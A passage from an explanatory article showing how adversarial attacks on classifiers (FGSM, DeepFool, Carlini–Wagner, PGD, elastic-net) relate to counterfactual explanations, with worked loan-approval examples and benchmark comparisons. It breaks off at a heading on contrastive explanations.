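# Using adversarial attacks to generate counterfactual explanations

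## Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations: two searches for a small change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. A counterfactual explanation is a statement or image showing a small change to an input that would have led to a different prediction. Security researchers look for adversarial examples to find out how easily a model fails, while researchers in explainable AI produce counterfactual explanations to tell people why a model made a decision and what would have changed it. Both groups need a procedure that finds a small change with a large effect on the prediction, and security researchers developed good ones first. Methods for explaining a model therefore often contain an adversarial attack, sometimes barely modified and sometimes with many added components.

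A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. For a loan application, the features might be income, age and number of open loans, and the classes "approve" and "refuse". For a colour photograph, the features are brightness values, three per pixel, so a small image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 of them. With only two classes, a single score f(x) is enough, where positive means approve and negative means refuse. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the prediction switches, which in this case is where f(x) = 0. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, f(x) = w·x + b, and the boundary is flat (a line for two features, a plane for three). A neural network passes the features through many layers of such sums with a nonlinear step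 between them, so its boundary bends.

The gradient of the score, written ∇f(x), is a list with one entry per feature. Each entry gives the rate at which the score changes when that feature alone increases a little. Anyone who can compute the gradient knows which small changes to the input will raise or lower the score.

### Where the two ideas came from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, labelled correctly, and computed a barely visible perturbation for each one that changed its label to "ostrich". The direction of the perturbation mattered far more than its size. A network still classified about half of a set of handwritten digits correctly when random noise made them hardly readable, but computed perturbations about a sixteenth as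 large reduced its accuracy to zero. Some of the altered digits also fooled networks trained separately on different data, so the errors could not be due only to the quirks of one network.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to the near-linear behaviour of neural networks. Suppose a linear score has n features whose weights have average size m. Shifting every feature by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the score increases it by εmn, so the effect grows with n even though no feature changes by more than ε. Their fast gradient sign method applies this idea to a neural network. It computes the gradient of the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), keeps only the sign of each entry, and shifts every pixel by ε in that direction. Researchers still dispute whether near-linearity is the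 main cause. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) lists several rival accounts, including the view of Ilyas and colleagues that the perturbations exploit patterns that predict the label but that people do not use. If that is right, an adversarial perturbation carries information about the model even when people cannot interpret it.

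Counterfactual explanations came to machine learning through law and philosophy. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) asked what an organisation could tell a person about an automated decision without explaining the model's inner workings. Lawyers were then arguing over whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation contained a right to explanation. Wachter and colleagues proposed statements such as "the bank refused the loan because the applicant earned £30,000, and would have approved it at £45,000". Such a statement may help the applicant understand the decision, contest it, or work out what to change before applying again. The literature calls this last use recourse.

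The philosopher David Lewis held that "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world where S holds. Wachter and colleagues replace possible worlds with inputs, so closeness becomes a computable distance.

They wrote that the usual definition of an adversarial perturbation, the smallest change to an image that alters its class, is "a counterfactual by a different name", and they recommended using the attackers' optimisation techniques to generate counterfactuals. *ATEX-CF* (2026) also borrows from attacks, using their strategies to choose which links to add to a graph when explaining a prediction about one of its nodes.

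### The shared problem

Given an input x, a model f and a desired output y_target, both searches look for the altered input x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y_target)

The term d(x, x′) grows as the altered input gets further from the original, and d′(f(x′), y_target) grows with the gap between the model's output and the desired one. The number λ weights the second term against the first. At λ = 0 the best solution is to change nothing. At a very high λ, a slightly better match to the target outweighs almost any added distance, so the search tends to end further from the original than it had to. Implementations therefore try a range of values. Wachter and colleagues use the squared difference between score and target as d′ and raise λ until the score comes close enough. Szegedy and colleagues put the weight on the distance instead and run a line search for a value at which the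 label flips.

The search for x′ is the training problem with the roles of the data and the weights swapped, so it holds the weights fixed and adjusts the data. Wachter and colleagues report that any optimiser able to train the classifier seems to do equally well in this search.

The search can get stuck in a local minimum, a solution that is better than any nearby but not the best overall. The standard remedy is to start again from several random points. An attacker keeps only the best result, but the others can be useful as explanations. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering the different minima as alternative explanations. For example, an applicant who cannot change her age may be able to pay off a debt.

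### Four ways to measure a change

The perturbation δ = x′ − x is a list of numbers, and there are several ways to measure its size. Suppose a loan model computes the score f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b from two features in comparable units. An applicant who scores −5 needs five more points to reach the boundary.

| Distance | What it measures | Cheapest δ that reaches the boundary | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
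| ℓ0 | number of features changed | (0, 1.25), or just as well (1.67, 0) | 1 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | (0, 1.25) | 1.25 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line length: the square root of the summed squares | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any one feature | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 |

The model and the gain in score are the same in every row, but ℓ1 puts the whole change on the feature that raises the score most per unit of change, ℓ2 divides it among the features in proportion to their weights, and ℓ∞ changes every feature by the same amount. With a thousand features, advice based on the ℓ1 row would still involve changing only one, while advice based on the ℓ∞ row would involve changing all of them.

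The ℓ0 norm counts changed features, so it most directly measures what an explainer wants to minimize, but a count has no gradient to follow, so many methods use ℓ1 instead. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes ℓ1 as a bridge between making few changes and making small ones. Wachter and colleagues also chose ℓ1, after rescaling each feature by its typical spread. Attacks on images mostly use ℓ2 or ℓ∞, since a change spread thinly over all the pixels is hard to see. Carlini and Wagner (2016) use three of these four norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, but acknowledge that none of them faithfully models human eyesight.

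### How three attacks search

DeepFool starts from the geometry of the ℓ2 row. When the boundary is flat, the shortest way to it is perpendicular, and the perturbation has an exact formula: δ = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the ℓ2 length of the weights. For the applicant above this gives 5·(3, 4)/25 = (0.6, 0.8). A network's boundary is curved, so Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, apply the formula repeatedly:

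1. Compute the score and its gradient at the current point.
2. Replace the network by the linear model with that score and that gradient, and step perpendicularly to its boundary.
3. Check the real network's prediction. If it has not changed, return to the first step from the new point.
4. Add up all the steps and multiply the total by 1.02, because the steps often converge on the boundary itself and the input has to end up past it.

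With more than two classes, DeepFool measures the distance to the flattened boundary of every rival class and steps towards the nearest, so the user does not choose the new label. This makes no difference for a loan decision with two outcomes, but for a photograph with a thousand possible labels, the search may end at a label the user has no interest in. The procedure is also greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. Still, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that its perturbations were about five times smaller on average than those of the fast gradient sign method, and about ten times smaller on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

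The Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack is the closest to the shared problem. Carlini and Wagner built it to break a defence that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and it succeeded on every image they tried. Its ℓ2 form minimises ‖δ‖² + c·g(x + δ), where c corresponds to λ. The function g compares logits, the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. It subtracts the target's logit from the highest logit among the other classes, and it stops falling once the target leads by a margin κ. At κ = 0, g stops falling as soon as the target's logit matches the highest of the others, so the objective doesn't reward changing the input any further. A larger κ gives a more confident misclassification but requires a larger change. Among seven candidates for g, the best produced perturbations about a third the size of those from the worst, which was the cross-entropy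 loss favoured in earlier attacks.

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so the attack optimises a free variable w and sets x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1). Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid image. To choose c, the attack runs twenty rounds of binary search, each with up to 10,000 optimisation steps, and keeps the smallest c that still flips the label. On handwritten digits, values of c below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always worked but gave needlessly large changes. Carlini and Wagner also describe an ℓ0 version, which runs the ℓ2 attack, freezes the pixels with the least influence, and repeats until only a small set of changeable pixels remains.

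Projected gradient descent (PGD) limits the size of the change in advance instead of searching for the smallest one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) allow any perturbation that changes no pixel by more than a budget ε, and within that box they seek the one that maximizes the loss. The search starts at a random point in the box. Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, moves every pixel by a small amount α according to the gradient's sign, and then projects the result back into the box by pulling back any pixel that has changed by more than ε. The steps repeat until the loss stops rising. A single step of size ε from the original image is the fast gradient sign method. To reach a chosen class, the attack lowers the loss for that class instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

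Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient-based search seldom misses a much better attack, though it does not rule out rare exceptions. PGD's fixed budget ε is awkward for explanation, because a changed prediction proves that some change within ε is enough but does not show whether a change half as large would also work.

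### What an attacker needs and what an explainer needs

Researchers commonly judge an altered input by five criteria. Flip rate, often called validity in the explanation literature, is the share of altered inputs that receive the intended new prediction. Proximity is how close the altered input is to the original under a chosen distance. Sparsity is how few features differ. In the table above, the changes (0, 1.25) and (0.6, 0.8) both move the applicant to the boundary, but (0, 1.25) is sparser and (0.6, 0.8) is closer in ℓ2 distance.

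Plausibility is how much the altered input looks like real data of the new class. Realistic data fill only a small region of all possible inputs, called the data manifold, and most combinations of pixel values or form entries lie outside it. Measuring plausibility requires knowledge of the data, which neither term of the shared formula supplies. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of fourteen counterfactual methods, uses a statistical model fitted to the data to measure how likely the altered input is. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) includes a simpler measure, the average distance from the altered input to the five nearest training examples.

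Fidelity is how far an explanation reflects what the explained model relies on. A counterfactual checked against that model correctly describes its behavior at that one point. Fidelity is lower when the search used a different model, or when the altered input includes changes that played no part in changing the prediction.

An attacker most needs a high flip rate, and needs proximity mainly to keep the change from being noticed. Sparsity is optional, since an attack can work by changing three pixels or by changing all of them imperceptibly. Plausibility helps if a person will inspect the input. An attacker can do without fidelity. Carlini and Wagner point out that someone with no access to a model's internals can train a substitute, attack it, and use the result against the real target. Freiesleben warns against using a substitute model to generate explanations, because it may make similar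 predictions for different reasons.

An explanation method has to account for all five criteria. Furman and colleagues note that early methods optimized only for flip rate and proximity, which often leads to unrealistic or impractical advice. The criteria also conflict, since the nearest input across the decision boundary is often neither the sparsest nor the most realistic.

Good scores for sparsity, proximity and closeness to the training data are so far only weak evidence that a method gives better explanations. Liedeker and colleagues asked 167 participants to rate 85 counterfactual explanations about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Across all the explanations, these measures had almost no correlation with perceived quality (below 0.1 in size), and the pattern differed between datasets. The study used a single generation method and was large enough to detect only strong relationships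 within each dataset, so weaker ones may exist.

### Advice on a form, noise on a photograph

On a loan form, the search can return something like the £45,000 sentence, but on a photograph it returns an image that looks the same and that the model labels "ostrich". Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) write in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* that minimising a loss plus a distance penalty generally works for tabular models but is prone to produce adversarial examples on images.

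Part of the difference comes from the number of features. Suppose that every weight in a linear model equals 1 and the input's score must rise by five points. With ten features, each must rise by half a unit, which anyone would notice. In the colour photograph of 196,608 values, raising 1,275 of them by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary digital image can record, is enough, and nobody would see the change. This effect does not require a complex neural network. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%, and their perturbation raised the error to 99%. They built the perturbation from the classifier's own weights, but to the eye it looked unrelated to 3s or 7s.

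It also matters whether single features mean something to people. A person can give "income" as a reason to someone else, but not the red value of one pixel. Requiring sparse changes does not solve this problem because, as Goldwasser and Hooker observe, a penalty on the number of changed pixels would rule out a change as simple as different lighting, which alters every pixel. Wachter and colleagues suspected that the altered photographs lie slightly outside the space of real images, and they advised against relying on counterfactuals for such data until researchers could describe that space better. Later authors disagree about what distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations. Freiesleben emphasizes misclassification, while *Counterfactual Training* (2026) emphasizes imperceptibility.

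The shared formula does not specify the distance measure or which inputs the search may visit, and it takes the model as given. Methods that turn an attack into an explanation change the distance measure, the allowed inputs, the model, or some combination of these.

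## Loan decisions: when an attack and an explanation return the same answer

On loan data, the output of an adversarial attack can serve as a counterfactual explanation almost unchanged. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) compares the counterfactual method of Wachter and colleagues with the DeepFool and C&W attacks, and derives the conditions under which all three return the same altered input. It does the same for two methods that search through a generative model. The conditions mostly concern the distance measure, and for an applicant with two features the arithmetic can be done by hand.

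### Wachter's method and its distance

Wachter's method minimises the shared formula with one particular distance:

λ · (f(x′) − s)² + Σₖ |x′ₖ − xₖ| / MADₖ

where s is the target score and the sum runs over the features. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k. To compute it, take the feature's median over the whole dataset, list how far each person lies from that median, and take the median of the list. For yearly incomes of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 1,000 thousand pounds, the median is 30, the distances from it are 10, 5, 0, 5 and 970, and the MAD is 5. The standard deviation of the same incomes is about 389, almost entirely because of one person.

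Dividing each feature's change by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) lets changes in pounds and years be added together. It also makes a change count for less in features that vary widely between people. The division fails when more than half of the people share one value, as they may on a yes/no entry for past default, because the MAD is then zero. Implementations need a substitute for the MAD on such features.

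Wachter and colleagues showed how much depends on the distance with a small neural network that predicts the first-year grades of law students. Its three features are race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. For five students, they asked what would have to be different for the predicted grade to equal the average. They kept the network and the optimiser the same and changed only the distance. These are the answers for a white student with a below-average prediction:

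| Distance | Grade average | LSAT score |
|---|---|---|
| (actual values) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| squared ℓ2, raw units | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| squared ℓ2, rescaled by each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| ℓ1 divided by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

American grade averages normally stop at 4, so nobody could follow the advice in the raw-units row. Squared ℓ2 in raw units penalizes a one-point change in grade average as much as a one-point change in exam score, although grades span a much narrower range. Rescaling removes the impossible grades, and using ℓ1 with rescaling leaves the grade average unchanged.

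The race feature needed a separate fix because the dataset records white as 0 and black as 1, but the unrestricted search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Attackers usually cap features to a sensible range, which would still allow 0.3. Wachter and colleagues instead ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with race fixed at 1, and kept the closer result. For both black students, this result changed race to white and raised the exam score, which shows that the network's predictions depend on race. For the three white students, the same network's counterfactuals left race unchanged. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual shows only some of the features a decision depends on, so the absence of race from an explanation is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

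Their other test used a network that estimates diabetes risk from eight features. They searched for changes to those features that would bring a woman's risk score to 0.5. With the ℓ1 distance, the explanations typically changed only a few features. According to one explanation, a woman would have scored 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3.

### The linear case by hand

Pawelczyk and colleagues replace the ℓ1 distance in Wachter's formula with squared ℓ2 and move the weight λ from the target term to the distance term, so the search minimises (f(x′) − s)² + λ‖δ‖². The search now has to lower λ until the score reaches the target, because a smaller λ gives distance less weight. They write that the search raises λ, which is right for Wachter's formula but not for their own.

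Take a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, and let m = s − f(x) be the gain in score that the applicant still needs. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, so the quantity to minimise is

(w·δ − m)² + λ‖δ‖²

Any part of δ at right angles to w adds length without changing the score. The best δ is therefore a multiple of w, written δ = t·w, and only the number t remains unknown. Substituting gives (t‖w‖² − m)² + λt²‖w‖². Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives t(‖w‖² + λ) = m, and so

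δ = m·w / (λ + ‖w‖²)

DeepFool's formula for a linear model is δ = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖². Its perturbation and the counterfactual's both point along w, so they can differ only in length. If the target is the decision boundary, then s = 0 and m = −f(x), and the difference between the two perturbations vanishes as λ approaches zero. The 2021 preprint by Pawelczyk and colleagues omits a factor of 1/λ at this step and gets a nonzero "optimal" λ, but the published paper has the correct formula.

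The C&W attack reaches the same point by a different route. With two classes whose logits are f and −f, and with approval as the target, it minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(0, −2f(x + δ))

Again the best δ is t·w. While the score is negative, both terms contribute to the loss, and the minimum is at t = c. Once the score reaches zero, the second term vanishes and moving further only adds distance, so t is the smaller of c and m/‖w‖². If c is below m/‖w‖², the applicant falls short of the boundary. Any c at or above this value gives exactly DeepFool's answer. Pawelczyk and colleagues state the match only for c = m/‖w‖², but it also holds for all larger values because the loss has a kink where the score is zero.

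On real networks, by contrast, a large c makes the change larger than it needs to be. Carlini and Wagner found on handwritten digits that the smallest c that worked gave a change that was within 5% of the best available one in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

Suppose a bank scores applicants on income and savings, both in units of £10,000, with w = (2, 1) and b = −4. An applicant who earns £10,000 and has £5,000 in savings has x = (1, 0.5) and a score of 2 + 0.5 − 4 = −1.5, so the bank refuses her a loan. She needs m = 1.5 more points, and ‖w‖² = 5.

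| Search | Setting | δ | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, before the final 1.02 | none | (0.6, 0.3) | 0 |
| Wachter with ℓ2 | λ = 1 | (0.5, 0.25) | −0.25 |
| Wachter with ℓ2 | λ = 0.01 | (0.599, 0.299) | −0.003 |
| C&W | c = 0.1 | (0.2, 0.1) | −1 |
| C&W | c = 0.3 or more | (0.6, 0.3) | 0 |

With λ = 1, Wachter's search stops short of the target score, and an applicant who made the suggested changes would be refused again. Any positive λ leaves a shortfall of λm/(λ + ‖w‖²) in the score, because the squared error flattens out near the target while the distance penalty does not.

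Advice that puts the applicant exactly on the boundary is also poor, since a small drop in savings would undo it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the same weakness in C&W examples with κ = 0. Each method can add a margin. DeepFool multiplies the perturbation by 1.02, which here gives a score of 0.03. Wachter's method can use a higher target score. If the score is the logit of a logistic regression and the bank wants an approval probability of 70%, the target becomes s = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, and the perturbation grows to about (0.94, 0.47). The C&W attack returns the same result with κ = 2s ≈ 1.69 and a large enough c. These settings change the size of the perturbation, but the ratio of the income change to the savings change stays at two to one.

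### The distance decides the advice

That proportion comes from the ℓ2 distance. With the same model, the same applicant and a target score of zero, other distances give her quite different instructions:

| Distance | δ | What the applicant reads |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (0.6, 0.3) | earn £6,000 more and save £3,000 more |
| ℓ1 | (0.75, 0) | earn £7,500 more |
| ℓ∞ | (0.5, 0.5) | earn £5,000 more and save £5,000 more |
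| ℓ1 divided by MAD | (0, 1.5) | save £15,000 more |

The last row assumes that the MAD is 0.5 for income and 2 for savings, so savings vary far more between people than income does. Plain ℓ1 picks the feature with the largest weight, which is income. Dividing by the MAD picks the feature with the largest weight times MAD, which is savings, because 1 × 2 = 2 for savings and 2 × 0.5 = 1 for income. The advice changes from income to savings although the bank's model has not changed.

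The result of an attack also depends on the distance it uses. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give versions of DeepFool for other norms, and the ℓ∞ version changes every feature by |f(x)| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. For this applicant that is 1.5/3 = 0.5, as in the table. Any search of this kind, if it succeeds and its penalty on distance is weak enough, ends at the nearest point on the boundary under its own distance. On a linear model, two such searches with the same distance therefore find the same point, unless several points are equally near. Wachter and colleagues objected in 2017 that the standard attacks used unsuitable distances and mostly made small changes to many variables. That objection concerns the choice of distance, and some attacks do change only a few features.

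The ℓ1 rows also illustrate the warning about race. "Earn £7,500 more" is a true statement about the model, but it leaves out savings, which have half the weight of income in the model. An applicant would be wrong to conclude from it that her savings did not matter.

Freezing the features an applicant cannot change has an effect like changing the distance again. Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that the search can take the derivative with respect to the changeable features only, which in the linear formula means setting the other entries of w to zero. For a pensioner whose income cannot rise, the ℓ2 answer becomes (0, 1.5). DeepFool with the same restriction would also return this answer, but ordinary DeepFool would still return a change that includes a higher income.

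They also argue that the MAD weights fit into their results, which is true if the distance stays ℓ2. Dividing each feature by its MAD multiplies its weight by that MAD, and the derivation still holds. In the example, the rescaled weights are (1, 2), and the answer in the original units is (0.15, 1.2), or £1,500 more income and £12,000 more savings. DeepFool in raw units still gives (0.6, 0.3), so the two answers match only if the attacker also rescales the features. Replacing ℓ1 with ℓ2 departs further from Wachter's method, and no rescaling can undo that change.

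### Searching through a generator

None of these distances takes into account whether real people resemble the altered applicant. The (0, 1.5) row describes a person who earns £10,000 and has £20,000 in savings, and the bank's records may contain few such people. Wachter and colleagues accept this limitation. Their method treats the features as independent of one another, which they defend because accurate causal models are hard to build and because a person checking her file for mistakes can reasonably treat the errors in it as independent. That assumption may not be adequate for someone who wants advice on what to do next.

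A generative model includes a decoder, or generator, which turns a short list of numbers called a latent code into a complete record. The decoder is trained on real data, so most codes produce records that look real. An encoder, or inverter, finds the code for a given record. A search can then change that code instead of changing the record's features directly.

Zhao, Dua and Singh built such an attack in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017). After training a generator and an inverter, it proceeds as follows:

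1. Compute the code z of the original input and set the radius r to zero.
2. Draw N random codes whose distance from z lies between r and r + Δr.
3. Decode each code into a record and obtain the classifier's prediction for it.
4. If every prediction is still the old one, increase r by Δr and draw again. Otherwise return the record with the changed prediction whose code lies nearest to z.

The attack never uses the classifier's gradient, so it works on a model that answers queries and reveals nothing else.

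*Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2019) presents C-CHVAE, a method designed for explanation. It uses a variational autoencoder, a generative model that jointly learns an encoder, which turns records into codes, and a decoder, which turns codes back into records. This version can handle numbers and categories in the same record. The search draws codes from a ball around the applicant's code and widens the ball until a decoded record receives the desired prediction. C-CHVAE can also hold protected features fixed. Its designers wanted counterfactuals that are close to regions with many real people and connected to them, because they thought an applicant would be more likely to be able to reach such a position.

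The two methods have almost identical formulas. The attack searches for the code z̃ that minimises ‖z̃ − z‖ while changing the prediction. C-CHVAE searches for the smallest δ such that decoding z + δ changes the prediction. If no features are protected and both methods use the same generator and encoder, then δ = z̃ − z and the two problems are the same.

Their answers can still differ because each method draws its codes at random. Pawelczyk and colleagues bound the difference. If the code C-CHVAE selects is within r₁ of the applicant's code and the one the attack selects is within r₂, the two selected codes are at most r₁ + r₂ apart. If the generator magnifies distances by a factor of at most L, the resulting records are at most L(r₁ + r₂) apart. The general formula they use for L gives a value that grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the bound can be very loose for a deep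 generator.

In the two-feature example, suppose that savings in the bank's data rise by £20,000 with every additional £10,000 of income. Realistic records near the applicant then lie on the line (1 + t, 0.5 + 2t), and a generator with the single number t as its code produces only points on that line. The score along it is −1.5 + 4t, which reaches zero at t = 0.375. Apart from sampling error, the attack and C-CHVAE would both return the change (0.375, 0.75), or £3,750 more income and £7,500 more savings. This change has an ℓ2 length of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for DeepFool's, because the generator keeps the altered applicant on the line.

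Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci list it as an advantage that nobody has to define a distance between inputs in advance. The method still uses a distance, but between codes, and the generator's training determines which records have nearby codes. A different generator could therefore lead to different advice from the same bank model.

### Tests on three datasets

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested how closely the methods agree on real records. They used three datasets:

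- Adult has 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
- COMPAS has 10,000 criminal defendants, and the task is to predict whether to release a defendant on bail.
- German Credit has 1,000 credit applications, and the task is to predict whether the applicant qualifies.

On each dataset they trained a logistic regression, whose logit is a linear function of the features, and a small neural network with hidden layers of 18, 9 and 3 units. They scaled every feature to lie between 0 and 1 and generated altered inputs that changed the prediction from unfavourable to favourable. All the methods measured distance with the ℓ2 norm and could change any feature.

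Pawelczyk and colleagues measured agreement partly by the share of people for whom two methods give nearly the same altered input. They divided the ℓ2 distance between the two altered inputs by the square root of the number of features and counted a match when the result was below a threshold of 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1. By this measure, Wachter's method was close to DeepFool and the C&W attack even at low thresholds, and C-CHVAE was closer to the natural adversarial attack than to DeepFool or C&W. The 0.1 threshold is rather generous, because it can match inputs that an applicant would probably regard as different advice. For example, with twenty features, two inputs that agree on nineteen and differ on the other by 40% of its range still count as a match, since 0.4/√20 is about 0.09.

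The other measure was Spearman's rank correlation between two perturbations. It compares the order in which they rank the features and equals 1 when the orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The averages were as follows, with LR for the logistic regression and NN for the neural network:

| Pair of methods | COMPAS, LR | COMPAS, NN | Adult, LR | Adult, NN | German Credit, LR | German Credit, NN |
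|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and C&W | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Wachter and DeepFool | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| C-CHVAE and natural attack | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Wachter and natural attack | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| C-CHVAE and C&W | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| C-CHVAE and DeepFool | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

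Each explanation method always correlated most strongly with an attack from its own family, gradient-based or generator-based, with a correlation between 0.90 and 1.00. Correlations across families ranged from 0.44 to 0.86. Wachter's method thus produced explanations more similar to C&W attacks than to C-CHVAE's explanations. The difference between families was smallest for the logistic regression on Adult, where C-CHVAE had a correlation of 0.90 with the natural adversarial attack and 0.86 with the C&W attack.

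Rank correlation ignores size, so the perturbations (0.6, 0.3) and (0.06, 0.03) correlate perfectly, although only one would get the applicant her loan. The gradient-based pairs scored no more than 0.95 on the logistic regressions, which is odd. With ℓ2 and a linear model, both perturbations should be multiples of w, so the correlation should be exactly 1 whatever λ and c are. The implementations probably explain the difference. The C&W attack keeps every feature between 0 and 1, and a yes/no feature starts at one end of that range, so it can move in only one direction. Wachter's method uses the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each feature and so can stray from the direction of w if it stops early.

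Agreement on the neural networks was about as high, between 0.92 and 0.98, although the theory covers them only through a linear approximation around each input. This is encouraging, but the networks may have learned nearly linear functions, since they were small and their accuracy on every dataset was within one percentage point of the logistic regression's. If a larger network had a sharply bent boundary, several points on it could be close to the input, and two searches using the same distance measure might return different ones.

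Pawelczyk and colleagues also checked their upper bounds on the distance between the attacks' answers and the explanations' answers. None failed, though for the logistic regressions this mainly confirms the algebra. The bounds were fairly tight on German Credit and looser on Adult, where the gradients were larger. For Wachter's method and DeepFool on a linear model with s = 0, the exact distance is |f(x)|·λ / (‖w‖(λ + ‖w‖²)). This distance shrinks as the applicant's score approaches the boundary, and on artificial two-feature data the answers were closer together for points near the boundary.

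The near-perfect agreement between C-CHVAE and the natural adversarial attack is the least surprising result. The original attack uses a generative adversarial network, which trains its generator against a second network that tries to tell generated records from real ones. For the comparison, Pawelczyk and colleagues gave the attack the encoder and decoder from C-CHVAE's autoencoder instead. With that change and no protected features, the two methods solve the same problem by nearly the same random search. The result does not show that the methods would agree if each used the generator its designers chose.

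The comparison with Wachter's method has a similar limit, since it replaced the MAD-weighted ℓ1 distance with ℓ2 and allowed race, gender and age to change. These choices make the methods easier to compare but remove things that an explainer would normally add. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether decision makers who issue counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models. Their results make the question reasonable for an explanation that uses ℓ2 and lets every feature change. But whether the model has been tricked also depends on whether the altered applicant would repay, and none of the formulas include that. A harder test would compare Wachter's original distance, with the unchangeable features frozen, against an unrestricted attack. In the two-feature example, that would mean comparing "save £15,000 more" with "earn £6,000 more and save £3,000 more".

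## Few features changed: contrastive explanations built on the elastic-net attack

Penalising Wachter's ℓ1 distance tends to change few features, whereas the C&W attack, which penalises the squared ℓ2 length, usually changes nearly all of them a little. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) added the two penalties together in the elastic-net attack, named after a statistical technique that uses the same sum. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) adapted this attack into the Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM), which explains a prediction partly by what the input lacks.

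### Two penalties in one attack

The elastic-net attack looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

c · g(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The function g is the C&W loss, and at β = 0 the whole formula is the C&W attack.

The loan applicant from the previous section shows what β does. Her score is 2 × income + savings − 4, and she needs 1.5 more points. If c is large enough for the search to reach the boundary, the best change is (0.6 + 0.1β, 0.3 − 0.2β) until the second entry reaches zero:

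| β | δ | What the applicant reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.3) | earn £6,000 more and save £3,000 more |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.1) | earn £7,000 more and save £1,000 more |
| 1.5 or more | (0.75, 0) | earn £7,500 more |

The change in savings drops to exactly zero because the ℓ1 penalty grows at the same rate, β, per unit of change, however small the change is. The squared penalty barely grows when the change is tiny, so on its own it leaves a tiny change in place.

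In practice the search needs an extra step to produce these exact zeros. Chen and colleagues first tried the C&W attack's tanh substitution, but on handwritten digits, raising β from 0 to 0.01 reduced the average ℓ1 size only from 22.5 to 22.3. They put this down to the kink in the ℓ1 penalty at zero, which ordinary gradient methods handle badly. Their solution was an algorithm called iterative shrinkage-thresholding. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the flip loss and the squared penalty, and then adjusts every feature separately:

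- If the feature differs from its original value by more than β, the algorithm moves it back towards that value by β.
- If it differs by β or less, the algorithm restores the original value.

Suppose β = 0.1 and a gradient step has left four pixels with changes of 0.35, 0.08, −0.25 and −0.04. Shrinkage turns these changes into 0.25, 0, −0.15 and 0, so two of the pixels return to their original values. Both papers give β as the threshold, although the standard threshold is β times the step size. At their initial step size of 0.01, this weights the ℓ1 penalty a hundred times more heavily than the formula above indicates.

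With shrinkage, the same increase in β reduced the average ℓ1 size on digits from 22.6 to 13.6 but raised the largest change to any one pixel from 0.51 to 0.85, on a scale where 1 is the difference between black and white. On ImageNet photographs, the version of the attack that keeps the result with the smallest ℓ1 size made a total change of 41, compared with 232 for the C&W attack, but its largest single change was about ten times as big. Both attacks reached the target label every time. A sparser perturbation thus has to make larger changes to the pixels it alters.

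### What an input has and what it lacks

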